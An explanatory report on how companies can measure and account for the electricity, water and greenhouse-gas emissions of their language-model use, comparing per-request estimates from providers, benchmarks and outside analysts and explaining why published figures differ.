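# The Environmental Footprint of Business Use of Large Language Models: Measuring and Reporting Energy, Water and Emissions

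## What does a company's use of a language model consume, and how is it counted?

A large language model is software that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies use such models for research, writing, coding, data analysis and customer service, often through products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The environmental footprint of that use is the electricity and water it consumes and the greenhouse gas emissions it causes. Most of this footprint arises in data centres (buildings filled with networked computers) owned by other firms. A *provider* runs a model and sells access to it. A *user company* buys that access, or runs a model itself, for its own operations.

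A company's use of a language model is hard to count because the consumption registers on the provider's meters, and the provider rarely shares the numbers. An employee's question adds almost nothing to the employer's own electricity bill. In June 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on the large AI companies to publish the full environmental impacts of their systems, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Aaron Yeardley, a scientist at the consultancy Tunley Environmental, wrote in an accountants' magazine in August 2026 that one query usually causes very small emissions. He added that companies with carbon-reduction plans should still not treat the technology as free of impact, because adoption is growing quickly and newer applications can need far more computing.

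World totals usually come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. At the time of that report, the agency projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its November 2026 World Energy Outlook has a slightly higher projection of roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes this figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have already announced.

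Those totals cover every kind of computing, from email and banking to video streaming. The IEA separates out "AI-focused" data centres, whose consumption grew by 50% in 2025. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) cites the agency's forecast that they will consume about 465 TWh in 2030, more than triple their 2025 consumption. That would be about half of the 950 TWh total, up from less than a third in 2025. Even this narrower figure does not measure the footprint of language models in business, because it includes everything else those data centres do, such as training new models, generating video and serving private users. The IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often and how intensively people use AI. A company that wants to know its own share has to calculate it from the bottom up, starting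 with what a single request consumes.

### From the screen to the data centre and back

A *request* is one message to a model together with its answer. When an employee types a question into an assistant, the laptop draws power that the employer already pays for and counts. Sending the message over the internet adds little to emissions. Llopis-Garcia, of the Barcelona firm SOMA AI, reports an estimate of 0.17% to 0.43% of the emissions from serving the request.

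In the data centre, the message reaches a server that typically holds eight *accelerators*, the specialised chips (GPUs or TPUs) that do most of the model's computation. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how much energy each request takes. The server's ordinary processors and memory also draw power. Providers keep *idle capacity*, machines that are powered and ready but not answering requests, so that users do not wait when demand jumps. More energy is lost in power distribution and used by the cooling that removes the heat. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* lists storage, networking equipment and uninterruptible power supplies (which bridge power cuts) alongside servers and cooling, and notes that the share of each varies greatly between types of data centre.

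Llopis-Garcia turns this chain into a multiplication. He starts from the electricity the accelerators use and applies three factors:

facility electricity = accelerator electricity × host uplift × idle uplift × PUE

The host uplift is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its accelerators. The idle uplift adds the electricity used by waiting machines. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and power distribution add a tenth. If these three factors were 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, which are invented values, the building would use almost two kilowatt-hours for each one used by the accelerators. A figure for accelerators alone can therefore differ from a figure for the whole facility by a factor of two, even if both are measured correctly. Comparing them requires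 knowing each figure's *system boundary*, the list of what it includes and leaves out.

Many data centres evaporate water to carry heat away. *Water usage effectiveness* (WUE) is the number of litres used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. The power stations that supply the data centre also use water, often far away, for cooling and through evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Total water use is the computing electricity multiplied by the WUE, plus the facility's whole electricity use multiplied by the litres per kilowatt-hour of the local power supply. The second part still applies when a data centre uses no water for cooling.

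### Tokens, inference and training

Providers bill by the *token*, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They count the text sent to the model as *input tokens* and the text it generates as *output tokens*. The input is usually much longer than what the employee typed, because it includes the provider's or the company's standing instructions, any documents or search results the software attaches, and the whole earlier conversation, which the software resends with every turn. If part of the input repeats text from a recent request, the provider can reuse stored results instead of processing that part again. The tokens in the reused part are called *cached* input tokens.

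Uncached input, cached input and output tokens need different amounts of energy. A model processes many input tokens at once but generates output one token at a time, so an output token takes more energy. Llopis-Garcia sets an uncached input token at 0.30 of the energy of an output token and a cached one at 0.05. With these weights, if a request has 2,000 uncached input tokens, 6,000 cached ones and a 400-token answer, the uncached input takes as much energy as 600 output tokens and the cached input as much as 300, so the answer accounts for less than a third of the total. The exact weights are a modelling choice. Bistline and colleagues, in another 2026 framework, use a similar ratio of one to three between input and output tokens, which they took from a 2024 paper by Patel and colleagues.

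Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text consists of output tokens, and the provider bills it as such even if the user never sees it. Llopis-Garcia assumes that reasoning multiplies the output of a message by 25, within a range of 10 to 50, and that the energy per token stays the same. This variation in output is a large part of why an average per request is misleading. According to the IEA, the energy for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. Video generation, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

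All of this is *inference*, the running of a finished model to answer requests. *Training* comes first, when the developer passes huge amounts of text through accelerators to set the model's internal values. Inference uses energy with every request, but training uses most of its energy before the model has any customers, so somebody has to decide how much of that energy to assign to each customer's request. Llopis-Garcia divides the disclosed emissions of the final training runs by the number of tokens the model will probably serve before the provider retires it.

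That choice leaves out the experiments and abandoned versions that precede a release. In the reconstructions he cites, final runs account for only 9.6% to 22.6% of research and development computing. Counting all development raises his figure for a mid-sized model to between 1.5 and 2.9 times its original value. He reports development on a separate line, partly because the work does not belong to any single model and partly because the estimate relies on sector-wide ratios. These reasons are fair, but a reader who sees only the main figure will miss the higher one, which is also defensible.

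*Embodied emissions* come from making and transporting servers and constructing the buildings that house them. For a mid-sized model on the world's average electricity supply, Llopis-Garcia attributes 2.8% of the footprint of inference to the servers and 1.3% to construction. On a very clean grid, the same hardware would make up a larger share because emissions from electricity would be lower.

### From kilowatt-hours to a company's accounts

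*Grid carbon intensity*, the amount of greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour on a given grid, is used to convert electricity use into emissions. It is measured in *carbon dioxide equivalent* (CO2e), which expresses methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. Llopis-Garcia uses 0.0265 kg CO2e per kilowatt-hour for Quebec, which runs almost entirely on hydropower, and 0.1744 kg for Canada as a whole, so the same request causes more than six times the electricity emissions at the Canadian average as in Quebec.

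Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports from the World Energy Outlook that natural gas should supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States by 2030, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union. If data centre emissions rise by 70% worldwide while electricity use doubles, the average kilowatt-hour gets about 15% cleaner, which is far too little to offset the growth. Companies can count their electricity emissions using either the local grid's average (the location-based method) or the clean-power contracts they hold (the market-based method), and the two can give very different results.

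Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that divides a company's annual emissions, called its *inventory*, into three scopes. *Scope 1* covers direct emissions, such as those from the company's own boilers and vehicles. *Scope 2* covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, mainly electricity. *Scope 3* covers all other emissions in its value chain, divided into fifteen categories, of which *Category 1* is purchased goods and services.

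Llopis-Garcia places purchased AI in Category 1, as an ordinary purchased service. The protocol's minimum boundary for that category is "cradle to gate", which covers all emissions in the product's life cycle until the customer receives it. The figure should therefore include a share of the emissions from the server and the building, as well as those from the electricity used to serve the request. The revised European reporting standards partly support this classification, as they call for companies to show purchased cloud computing and data-centre services, where applicable, as a sub-category of Category 1. They do not name AI, so including it there is still an interpretation, though a natural one.

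The protocol recommends that a company report capital goods, such as machines, in full in the year it acquires them. Llopis-Garcia argues that this rule covers only a company's own purchases, which fall under Category 2, so a supplier can still spread the emissions from making a server over years of requests. The electricity in a provider's Scope 2 is counted again in its customers' Scope 3. Value-chain accounting intends this overlap, since the scopes describe what each company is involved in. Different companies' inventories should therefore not be added together to get a world total.

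### Four ways to obtain AI

How much a company can find out about what its use of a language model consumes depends largely on how it accesses the model. It can connect its own software to a model through a *programming interface* (API), buy licences for employees, use an AI feature inside another product, or run a model on its own servers.

| Route | Usage record | Place in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
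| Programming interface | Input, cached and output tokens, by model | Scope 3, Category 1 |
| Employee licence | Messages or active users, sometimes tokens | Scope 3, Category 1 |
| Feature inside other software | Usually only the amount spent | Scope 3, Category 1 |
| Own servers | Electricity readings and hardware invoices | Electricity in Scope 2, hardware in Scope 3, Category 2 |

Of the three ways to buy access to a model, the programming interface leaves the best record, because the provider charges by the token and has to itemise usage. The records that come with licences are less predictable. Anthropic's Claude Enterprise gives customers on a usage-based plan token counts by user and by model, but gives customers who pay per seat only usage credits. Llopis-Garcia found that Microsoft's administrative reports for 365 Copilot give the prompts submitted and the days of activity but not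 the model. Without knowing the model, a company can only guess how much energy each prompt used.

Use is hardest to see when AI is a feature inside other software, such as a customer-service or accounting package. The software vendor holds the contract with the AI provider, and the token counts never reach the customer's billing portal. The customer knows what it paid, but the price often covers a bundle that includes more than AI. A typical company gets AI through several routes at once, so it has to treat each service separately and choose a calculation method that fits the records it has.

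A company that runs its own servers can meter the electricity they use, including for cooling, and knows which grid supplied it. The electricity goes into Scope 2, any diesel for a backup generator into Scope 1, and the manufacture of the machines into Scope 3, Category 2. Renting accelerators from a cloud provider looks similar to the engineers, but the provider still owns the hardware, and Llopis-Garcia keeps the rental in Scope 3, Category 1. He counts the accelerator-hours on the contract and assumes full working power for all of them, including those when the company left the machines idle.

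## How is the energy of one request measured or estimated?

A company that buys access to a model cannot meter its energy use and has to rely on other people's figures. These come from providers that measured their own machines, researchers who ran freely downloadable models on hardware they controlled, and analysts who estimated a closed model's energy use from what they could observe from outside. For a short text request to a general-purpose model, most headline figures since 2025 are between 0.1 and 0.5 watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt LED bulb uses 0.3 Wh in a little under two minutes. Long documents and lengthy reasoning can raise the figure a hundredfold.

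### The chain with numbers in it

Each of these figures covers some or all of the chain from the previous section: accelerator energy × host uplift × idle uplift × PUE. Llopis-Garcia fills in the values for three size classes of model. His mid-size class starts above 15 billion parameters (the internal values that training sets) and ends at 70 billion, with higher limits for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Providers of closed models rarely disclose the size, so he sorts those models by price tier. The five open models in the mid-size class used an average of 0.4285 joules of accelerator energy per output token on Nvidia's H100 chip. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so 1,000 tokens take 0.119 Wh at the accelerators. The rest is multiplication:

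- 0.119 Wh × 1.50 for the rest of the server gives 0.179 Wh
- 0.179 Wh × 1.10 for idle machines gives 0.196 Wh
- 0.196 Wh × 1.20 for cooling and power distribution gives 0.236 Wh

The building therefore draws almost exactly twice as much power as the accelerators. The result equals 0.236 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, a more convenient unit for a company with a monthly bill.

A request contains input as well as output, so the input is converted to an equivalent number of output tokens. Under the weights from the previous section, an uncached input token counts as 0.30 of an output token. The benchmark behind the 0.4285 joules divides all the accelerator energy of a request by its output tokens alone, so the figure already includes the energy of reading the benchmark's own input. To avoid counting that energy twice, Llopis-Garcia divides the weighted total by 1.339. His typical short chat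 exchange has 928 input tokens, including the earlier conversation, and 282 output tokens. It counts as (282 + 0.30 × 928) ÷ 1.339, or about 419 tokens, and a mid-size model uses roughly 0.1 Wh to answer it.

| Size class | Open models in the average | Accelerators, Wh per 1,000 tokens | Facility, Wh per 1,000 tokens | One short chat exchange, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.030 |
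| Mid-size | 5 | 0.119 | 0.236 | 0.099 |
| Frontier (the largest) | 3 | 0.443 | 0.878 | 0.367 |

The evidence for the three multipliers is uneven. The host uplift of 1.50 is supported by a direct measurement. Latif and colleagues metered a server with eight H100s at the rack's power supply and recorded 7.92 kilowatts, 1.52 times what the chips drew while running at 93% of their rated power. However, that server was training a model, not answering requests. The idle uplift comes from a single provider, Google. The PUE of 1.20 is Llopis-Garcia's choice. It is slightly above the averages that Google (1.09), Amazon (1.14) and Microsoft (1.17) report for their data centres, and well below the 1.56 that operators reported in a 2024 industry survey. If all three multipliers take their high values (1.88, 1.20 and 1.45), the mid-size figure rises from 0.236 to 0.389 Wh.

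The starting figure matters more than any of them. The benchmark tests each model with many combinations of chip count and batch size, and Llopis-Garcia takes the most efficient one that still sends each user at least 20 tokens a second. He reasons that a provider trying to cut costs would run the model that way. Averaging all the combinations that meet this minimum speed raises the mid-size figure to 0.679 Wh per 1,000 tokens, nearly three times as much. He uses that as the upper end of his range and concedes that his central value for mid-size models is more likely too low than too high. Nobody has checked that central value against a meter in a working data centre.

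### What providers measured themselves

Google is the only provider to break its energy use into components. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the Gemini Apps assistant while it served the public. They all work for Google, and only Google holds the data.

Google's team first listed every model behind the assistant, including the small ones that rank answers or decide where to send a prompt. Google's records show which machines ran each model and when, and sensors at the machines' power supplies measure the power of the accelerators separately from that of the host (the ordinary processor and memory that run them). For each model, the team calculated total energy by multiplying power by the hours the machines were assigned to it, and then by the site's PUE. They calculated the idle share by multiplying the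 time machines spent waiting by their idle power, and split the remainder between accelerators and host in proportion to their power. Finally, they divided each part by the number of prompts over the same period, which was always at least a day.

For May 2025, the result was 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt. To calculate what a typical laboratory benchmark would have shown, the team counted only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, where the machines are busiest. This gave 0.10 Wh.

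| Component, Wh per median prompt | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power distribution | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.10 Wh has two causes. Counting only the busiest sites lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.17 Wh, and counting only the accelerators' energy lowers it further to 0.10 Wh. The full chain of adjustments multiplies accelerator energy by about 1.7 in Google's fleet and by almost 2.0 in Llopis-Garcia's version. These multipliers are not independent, because he took his adjustment for idle capacity from the Google study.

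Elsworth and colleagues calculated the median by averaging the energy per prompt for each model, ranking the models by that average, and taking the average of the model that handled the middle prompt of the day. Because they did not rank individual prompts, the figure hides all the variation between short and long prompts to the same model. It can also fall when Google moves ordinary traffic to a smaller model, even if no model has become more efficient. Google reports that the figure fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and attributes 23-fold of that to model improvements and 1.4-fold to better use of machines. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up the mean. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical user, but the total energy Google used equals the mean times the number of prompts, and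 the study does not give the mean.

The study's measurement boundary excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the internet connection. The study estimates that the network inside the data centre uses negligible energy for a text prompt. For a company using the model, the lack of token counts is a more practical problem, because without them it cannot scale 0.24 Wh to a request with a forty-page contract attached.

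The French developer Mistral instead used a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from the manufacture of its parts onwards. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) estimates that a 400-token answer from Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, emits 1.14 grams of CO2e, consumes 45 millilitres of water, and causes a small depletion of mineral resources. These figures cover the manufacture of the servers and all the electricity for serving the answer, including processors and cooling, but not the user's device. Mistral reports training separately. The company did the assessment with ADEME, the French ecological transition agency, and the consultancy Carbone 4. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it.

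This boundary is wider than Google's, but Mistral gives no figure in watt-hours, and outsiders cannot work one out. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at the world-average carbon intensity that Llopis-Garcia uses, the answer would have taken about 2.4 Wh. The same emissions would mean about 21 Wh on the much cleaner French grid. Actual electricity use would be lower on either grid, because an undisclosed part of the 1.14 grams comes from making the hardware. Mistral AI calls the study a first approximation and notes that no reliable inventory yet exists of the materials and energy that go into making a graphics chip, so it had to approximate the chip's impact too. A more transferable finding is that a model ten times larger has roughly ten times the impact for the same number of tokens.

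In a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how the figure was calculated, what it includes or what an average query is. In Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, Sasha Luccioni, climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the single number and said that a rigorous answer would need a range.

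### Benchmarks on open models

Anyone can download an open model, run it on a machine with power sensors, and publish the energy it used. Other people can then repeat the measurement. But a laboratory has no customer traffic, so the researchers have to decide how heavily to load the machine.

The ML.ENERGY leaderboard, which supplies Llopis-Garcia's starting figures, reports energy use under conditions meant to resemble those at a busy provider. Mosharaf Chowdhury's group at the University of Michigan produces it, and its third version has data from February 2026. The group loads a model into vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and sends it a stream of chat conversations. Each turn is a separate request that includes the whole earlier conversation, as in a real assistant. Once the batch is full and the load is steady, the group measures the energy the accelerators use and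 divides it by the number of output tokens to get joules per output token. It repeats this for different numbers of chips and different batch sizes, on both the H100 and Nvidia's newer B200.

The results show that a model's name is a poor guide to its energy use. The University of Michigan's *AI Energy Use* (2026) reports that consumption can vary dramatically with a model's design and deployment, and the leaderboard data support this. On H100s, the energy use of the three frontier-size models that Llopis-Garcia averages ranges from 67% below their mean to 55% above it. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, needs about 37% less energy per token on the B200 than on the H100.

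ML.ENERGY measures only the energy used by the accelerators, so a full estimate has to add the host, idle machines and cooling. The leaderboard gives one value for each configuration and no spread between repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how much of a small difference is noise. It also assumes batches are always full, and a provider with little traffic at night will use more energy per request than it would with full batches.

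By contrast, AI Energy Score runs every model on the same task on H100 chips and records the energy used with a program called CodeCarbon. Luccioni developed the score with Boris Gamazaychikov to give models an energy label like the one on a refrigerator. According to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*, at launch it covered 166 models across ten tasks, including text generation, summarising and image generation, and rated each model from one to five stars. Developers of closed models can submit them through a secured test environment.

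AI Energy Score processes one request at a time so that batching doesn't give any model an advantage in the ranking. Commercial servers share their power among many requests, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to commercial use. Elsworth and colleagues expect the restriction to raise the energy per prompt. The score counts only the graphics chips. The suggested adjustments are to add 30% for the rest of the server and use a PUE of 1.2, with nothing for idle machines. The second version added reasoning models, which on average used about 30 times the energy of models without reasoning.

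Because of such choices, two methods can give very different results for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues found that published measurements of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, an open model from Meta, ranged from about 580 to about 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or from about 1.7 to 0.3 Wh per prompt.

Small-scale tests can differ greatly from commercial conditions. Hugging Face ran OpenAI's open models on a machine with eight A100 chips, an older Nvidia design, and used CodeCarbon to record the energy for 100 sample prompts. With answers of only 25 tokens, the 20-billion-parameter model used 0.49 Wh per query and the 120-billion-parameter model used 1.84 Wh. The smaller model's result equals almost 20 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, compared with Llopis-Garcia's accelerator figure of 0.119 for mid-size models. Older chips and very short answers probably explain part of the gap,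 but the tests are too different to determine how much. Such tests are useful for comparing models on one machine, but multiplying their results by the number of questions staff ask would not reliably estimate a company's energy use.

### Working out a closed model from outside

Most companies use closed models, which nobody outside the provider can load onto a test machine. Science News notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have the energy data but do not share it. Outsiders can still observe how quickly the model answers.

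Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, built an estimate for 30 models on that observation. Their formula treats a request as a period of time during which it occupies part of a server:

energy = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + delay before the first token) × the request's share of server power × PUE

Only the first bracket is based on observation. The team took each model's speed and delay from public tests of its API at three request lengths, and used both the median and the spread of the results. Everything about the server is assumed. For the large OpenAI and Anthropic models, the team assumed a standard Nvidia machine with eight chips and a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts. They assumed that each model occupies all eight chips and answers eight requests at once, with the chips at 45% to 60% of their maximum power and the rest of the machine at 50%. For models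 on Microsoft's cloud, they used Microsoft's PUE of 1.12. The calculation excludes idle machines.

Under these assumptions, a request to a large model takes about 6% of the server's maximum power, or roughly 650 watts. GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time, needed 0.42 Wh for a request with 100 input and 300 output tokens, or about two seconds at that power. A request with 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens needed 1.79 Wh. Energy use varied much more between models. For the long request, the small GPT-4.1 nano needed 0.45 Wh and the reasoning model o3 needed 39 Wh.

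The weakest assumption in this estimate is the batch size of eight. Jegham and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 16 plausible, and in their formula halving the batch size doubles the energy per request. With the same observed speed, GPT-4o's 0.42 Wh could therefore be 0.84 Wh at a batch size of 4 or 0.21 Wh at 16. A more fundamental problem is that the formula gives a higher energy estimate for a slower answer, but a provider that puts more requests in each batch also answers more slowly while using less energy per request. From speed alone, an outsider cannot distinguish an old chip from a new one running large batches.

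The team faced this problem with GPT-4o mini, which answered more slowly than the larger GPT-4o. They concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips, partly because the same model was faster on Microsoft's service. A statistical test confirmed that the difference between the two services was not due to chance, but it could not confirm that the chips caused it. The estimate for GPT-4o mini, also 0.42 Wh for a short request, depends on the team's inference about the chips.

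Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, ignored speed and started from the arithmetic a model has to perform. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) goes through it step by step for GPT-4o:

1. The model uses about 100 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter requires two operations. A 500-token answer takes 100 trillion operations.
2. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at its peak, so the answer needs about a tenth of a second.
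3. In practice, chips that serve language models reach only about 10% of their peak, which makes it one second.
4. Each chip, with its share of the server and the building, has a maximum draw of 1,500 watts and uses about 70% of it. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 Wh, or roughly 0.3.

None of these numbers was measured on GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and the 100 billion figure is a deliberately high guess. The answer length is also a deliberately high guess, since the average answer in a large collection of chatbot conversations had fewer than 270 tokens. The 10% figure is the least certain. To check it, the analysis compares the cost of renting chips with the price of answers from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that several firms sell access to. At full efficiency, a million output tokens would cost about 22 cents in chip rental, while sellers charged $3.50 on average.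 If the sellers made no profit, their chips would be running at about 6% of peak.

Under other plausible assumptions, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Long inputs change it most. A 10,000-token document raises the estimate to about 2.5 Wh, and 100,000 tokens raise it to almost 40 Wh, although Epoch AI expects that better software could greatly reduce this.

The 0.3 Wh estimate is close to Jegham and colleagues' 0.42 Wh partly by coincidence. The first assumes 500 output tokens and the second 300, so the estimates differ by more than a factor of two per output token.

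Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, which runs many of OpenAI's models in its data centres, estimated the energy per request for models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 servers. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, they combined the rate at which a server produces tokens, the power it draws and an allowance for the building's other energy use. Assuming 500 input tokens and a typical 300 output tokens, they calculated a median of 0.31 Wh per request, with the middle half of cases between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For requests 15 times longer, such as those with extended reasoning, the median rose to 3.91 Wh. They concluded that widely cited estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. Microsoft has an interest in that conclusion, but the 0.31 Wh median is close to what Epoch AI and Google estimated by other methods.

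A median is a poor basis for fleet totals. At the median of 0.31 Wh each, one billion requests a day would take 0.31 gigawatt-hours. Oviedo and colleagues estimate the daily demand at 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.7 Wh for the average request, more than twice the median. According to Llopis-Garcia, only the fleet total includes a factor of 1.31 for networking, spare machines and daily swings in demand. That factor accounts for a minority of the difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from long requests, which raise the average above the median.

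The Sustainable AI Group published the most recent of these attempts, the CLEER report (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), in September 2026, with Jegham as first author. The report replaces the fixed batch of eight with an estimate for each model. According to Llopis-Garcia, the team matches a closed model with the five most similar open models that have been measured, then infers the batch size that would produce the closed model's published speed and delay. The method can therefore attribute a model's slowness to a server handling many requests at once, which the earlier formula could not do. It still assumes that a closed model behaves like the open models it is matched with, though its provider may have better software or chips of its own design.

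The report covers only the accelerators. A companion document by Gamazaychikov and colleagues multiplies accelerator energy by 1.50 for the server, 1.10 for idle machines and 1.45 for data-centre overhead (PUE). The combined factor is 2.4, compared with Llopis-Garcia's 2.0, and would raise the estimate for the same mid-size model from 0.236 to 0.285 Wh per 1,000 tokens. The combined uncertainty is 62% upwards. The group's public dashboard gives energy per working session for six reference tasks rather than per token, so a company cannot apply the figures directly to the token counts on its bill.

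### Prediction tools and their errors

Companies usually estimate the energy of their own requests with software, and some of these tools work from physics. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) counts the calculations and the memory traffic that a request causes on an H100 graphics chip and multiplies each by the energy it uses per unit. It assumes six operations per parameter for each token, where Epoch AI assumed two. At 0.52 trillionths of a joule per operation, a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 0.22 joules per token for calculation, plus the energy for memory traffic. The method needs no access to the machine, so a company can use it to choose between models before buying anything. It covers only the graphics chips and is not intended to replace a power meter.

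Other tools use prediction models trained on benchmark results. *From Prompts to Power* (2025) describes one such model, which its developers turned into a browser extension that estimates the energy used by chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The consultancy Accenture has a similar project. In *SEALing the Gap*, Pathania, Mehra and colleagues (2026) trained a tool named SEAL on about 3,000 benchmark results. It predicts the energy of a prompt from seven inputs, including the number of tokens, model size, chip type and delay per token. For closed models, the user has to guess some of these inputs.

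These tools need testing against real measurements, and the tests so far are modest. Pathania and colleagues checked SEAL on two small open models, for which other researchers had published the energy used by a prompt with 38 input and 64 output tokens. SEAL overestimated both, giving 426 joules against a measured 350 and 707 against a measured 602. They report an average error of 17.8%, calculated by dividing each error by the midpoint between estimate and measurement. Dividing by the measurement instead gives an average error of about 20%.

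Even software that runs on the same machine as the model can estimate its energy use poorly. Researchers compared established estimation methods with ground-truth measurements across hundreds of AI experiments. The tools they considered include CodeCarbon, which AI Energy Score and the Hugging Face test use, and the ML Emissions Calculator, which bases its estimates on hardware type and hours of use. The estimates rose and fell with true consumption but were consistently off by up to 40%. The experiments covered machine learning in general, so this figure may not apply exactly to language models. Still, the results suggest that such a tool's rankings are more reliable than its absolute numbers.

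Estimates for closed models have a further source of error because they rely on guesses about size, chips and batches. SEAL's developers tested the effect of size by having the tool predict energy use for models larger than any in its training data, which stopped at 111 billion parameters. The average error for output tokens rose from 7% to 32%. They built a separate version for such models because many current commercial models exceed 111 billion parameters. No major provider publishes the energy its models use per token, so outsiders cannot run the same check on the models companies buy.

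## Why do published energy figures differ?

The largest of three energy figures published in 2025 is about 170 times the smallest, but all three could be roughly right because they refer to different models, answer lengths and ways of averaging. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Sam Altman gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query. The University of Rhode Island's AI lab estimated that a medium-length answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 can use up to 40 Wh.

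Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh but did not explain how the figure was calculated. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the passage, in which Altman compares this to running an oven for a little over a second. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, David Mytton welcomed a number from the company itself but noted that it left out a lot of information. OpenAI's teaching site cites Epoch AI's outside estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical GPT-4o query. The two numbers are close, but that is weak support for either until OpenAI explains where 0.34 comes from.

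Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* explains how the Rhode Island lab arrived at 40 Wh. The lab timed GPT-5's responses and multiplied the time by the assumed power draw of Nvidia servers in Microsoft's data centres, much as Jegham and colleagues did for earlier models. The average for a 1,000-token answer was 18.35 Wh, less than half the headline figure. The same method gave 2.12 Wh for GPT-4 and 25.35 Wh for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI had not disclosed its hardware, and the estimate is wrong if GPT-5 ran on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which can be up to four times faster.

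### What the figure covers

Counting the whole data centre instead of the accelerators alone multiplies a figure by between 1.7 and 2.4, depending on the chain of adjustments.

A recent measurement supports adjustments of this size. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) read the power sensors of a whole server while it ran an open model with 27 billion parameters. The graphics chips used 55% to 59% of the electricity, so the server drew 1.7 to 1.8 times as much as those chips, not counting the electricity used to cool the building. This ratio is higher than the 1.5 that Llopis-Garcia uses for servers with eight graphics chips, probably because the measured server had two large processors for only two graphics chips.

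The choice between median and mean makes a difference of similar size. In the usage data behind Llopis-Garcia's defaults, the median chat exchange has about 1,200 tokens and the mean almost 2,000, because a few exchanges are very long. After weighting the tokens by energy, the mean is 1.46 times the median. Multiplying Google's median of 0.24 Wh by 1.46 gives 0.35 Wh, almost exactly Altman's mean of 0.34 Wh. The match may be an accident, but the two published figures could belong to very similar services.

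### What the request contains

The length of the request explains more of the 170-fold gap than the boundary or the average, neither of which comes close to accounting for it. Published estimates often understate request length. In a sample from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the input that a provider would bill was 6.4 times as long as the text users typed, and 10.8 times as long in conversations with several turns. One widely used collection has 95 tokens per prompt, compared with 928 input tokens in Llopis-Garcia's typical chat exchange.

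By his weights, a short chat exchange with a mid-size model uses 0.10 Wh, and one that includes a document of moderate length (3,293 tokens in, 383 out) uses about 0.24 Wh. An automatic code completion, in which the model reads 1,944 tokens and writes only 8, also uses about 0.10 Wh. An estimate that counts only output tokens would put that completion close to zero.

Model size has a larger effect. Llopis-Garcia's frontier-size models use about twelve times as much energy per token as his small ones, and individual models differ more than class averages do. Willison, summarising a press investigation, reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 used 114 joules (0.03 Wh) per response, while the 405-billion-parameter version used 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh), 59 times as much. Google, Altman and the Rhode Island lab published their figures without stating model size.

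Reasoning can increase energy use by a similar factor, as the thirtyfold average in AI Energy Score's second version suggests. Luo and colleagues found a far smaller effect when they switched reasoning on and off in a single model. With reasoning on, the model generated 75% more tokens on competition maths problems and 21% more on an easier set. Energy per token changed by less than 1%, so nearly all the extra energy went to generating the additional tokens.

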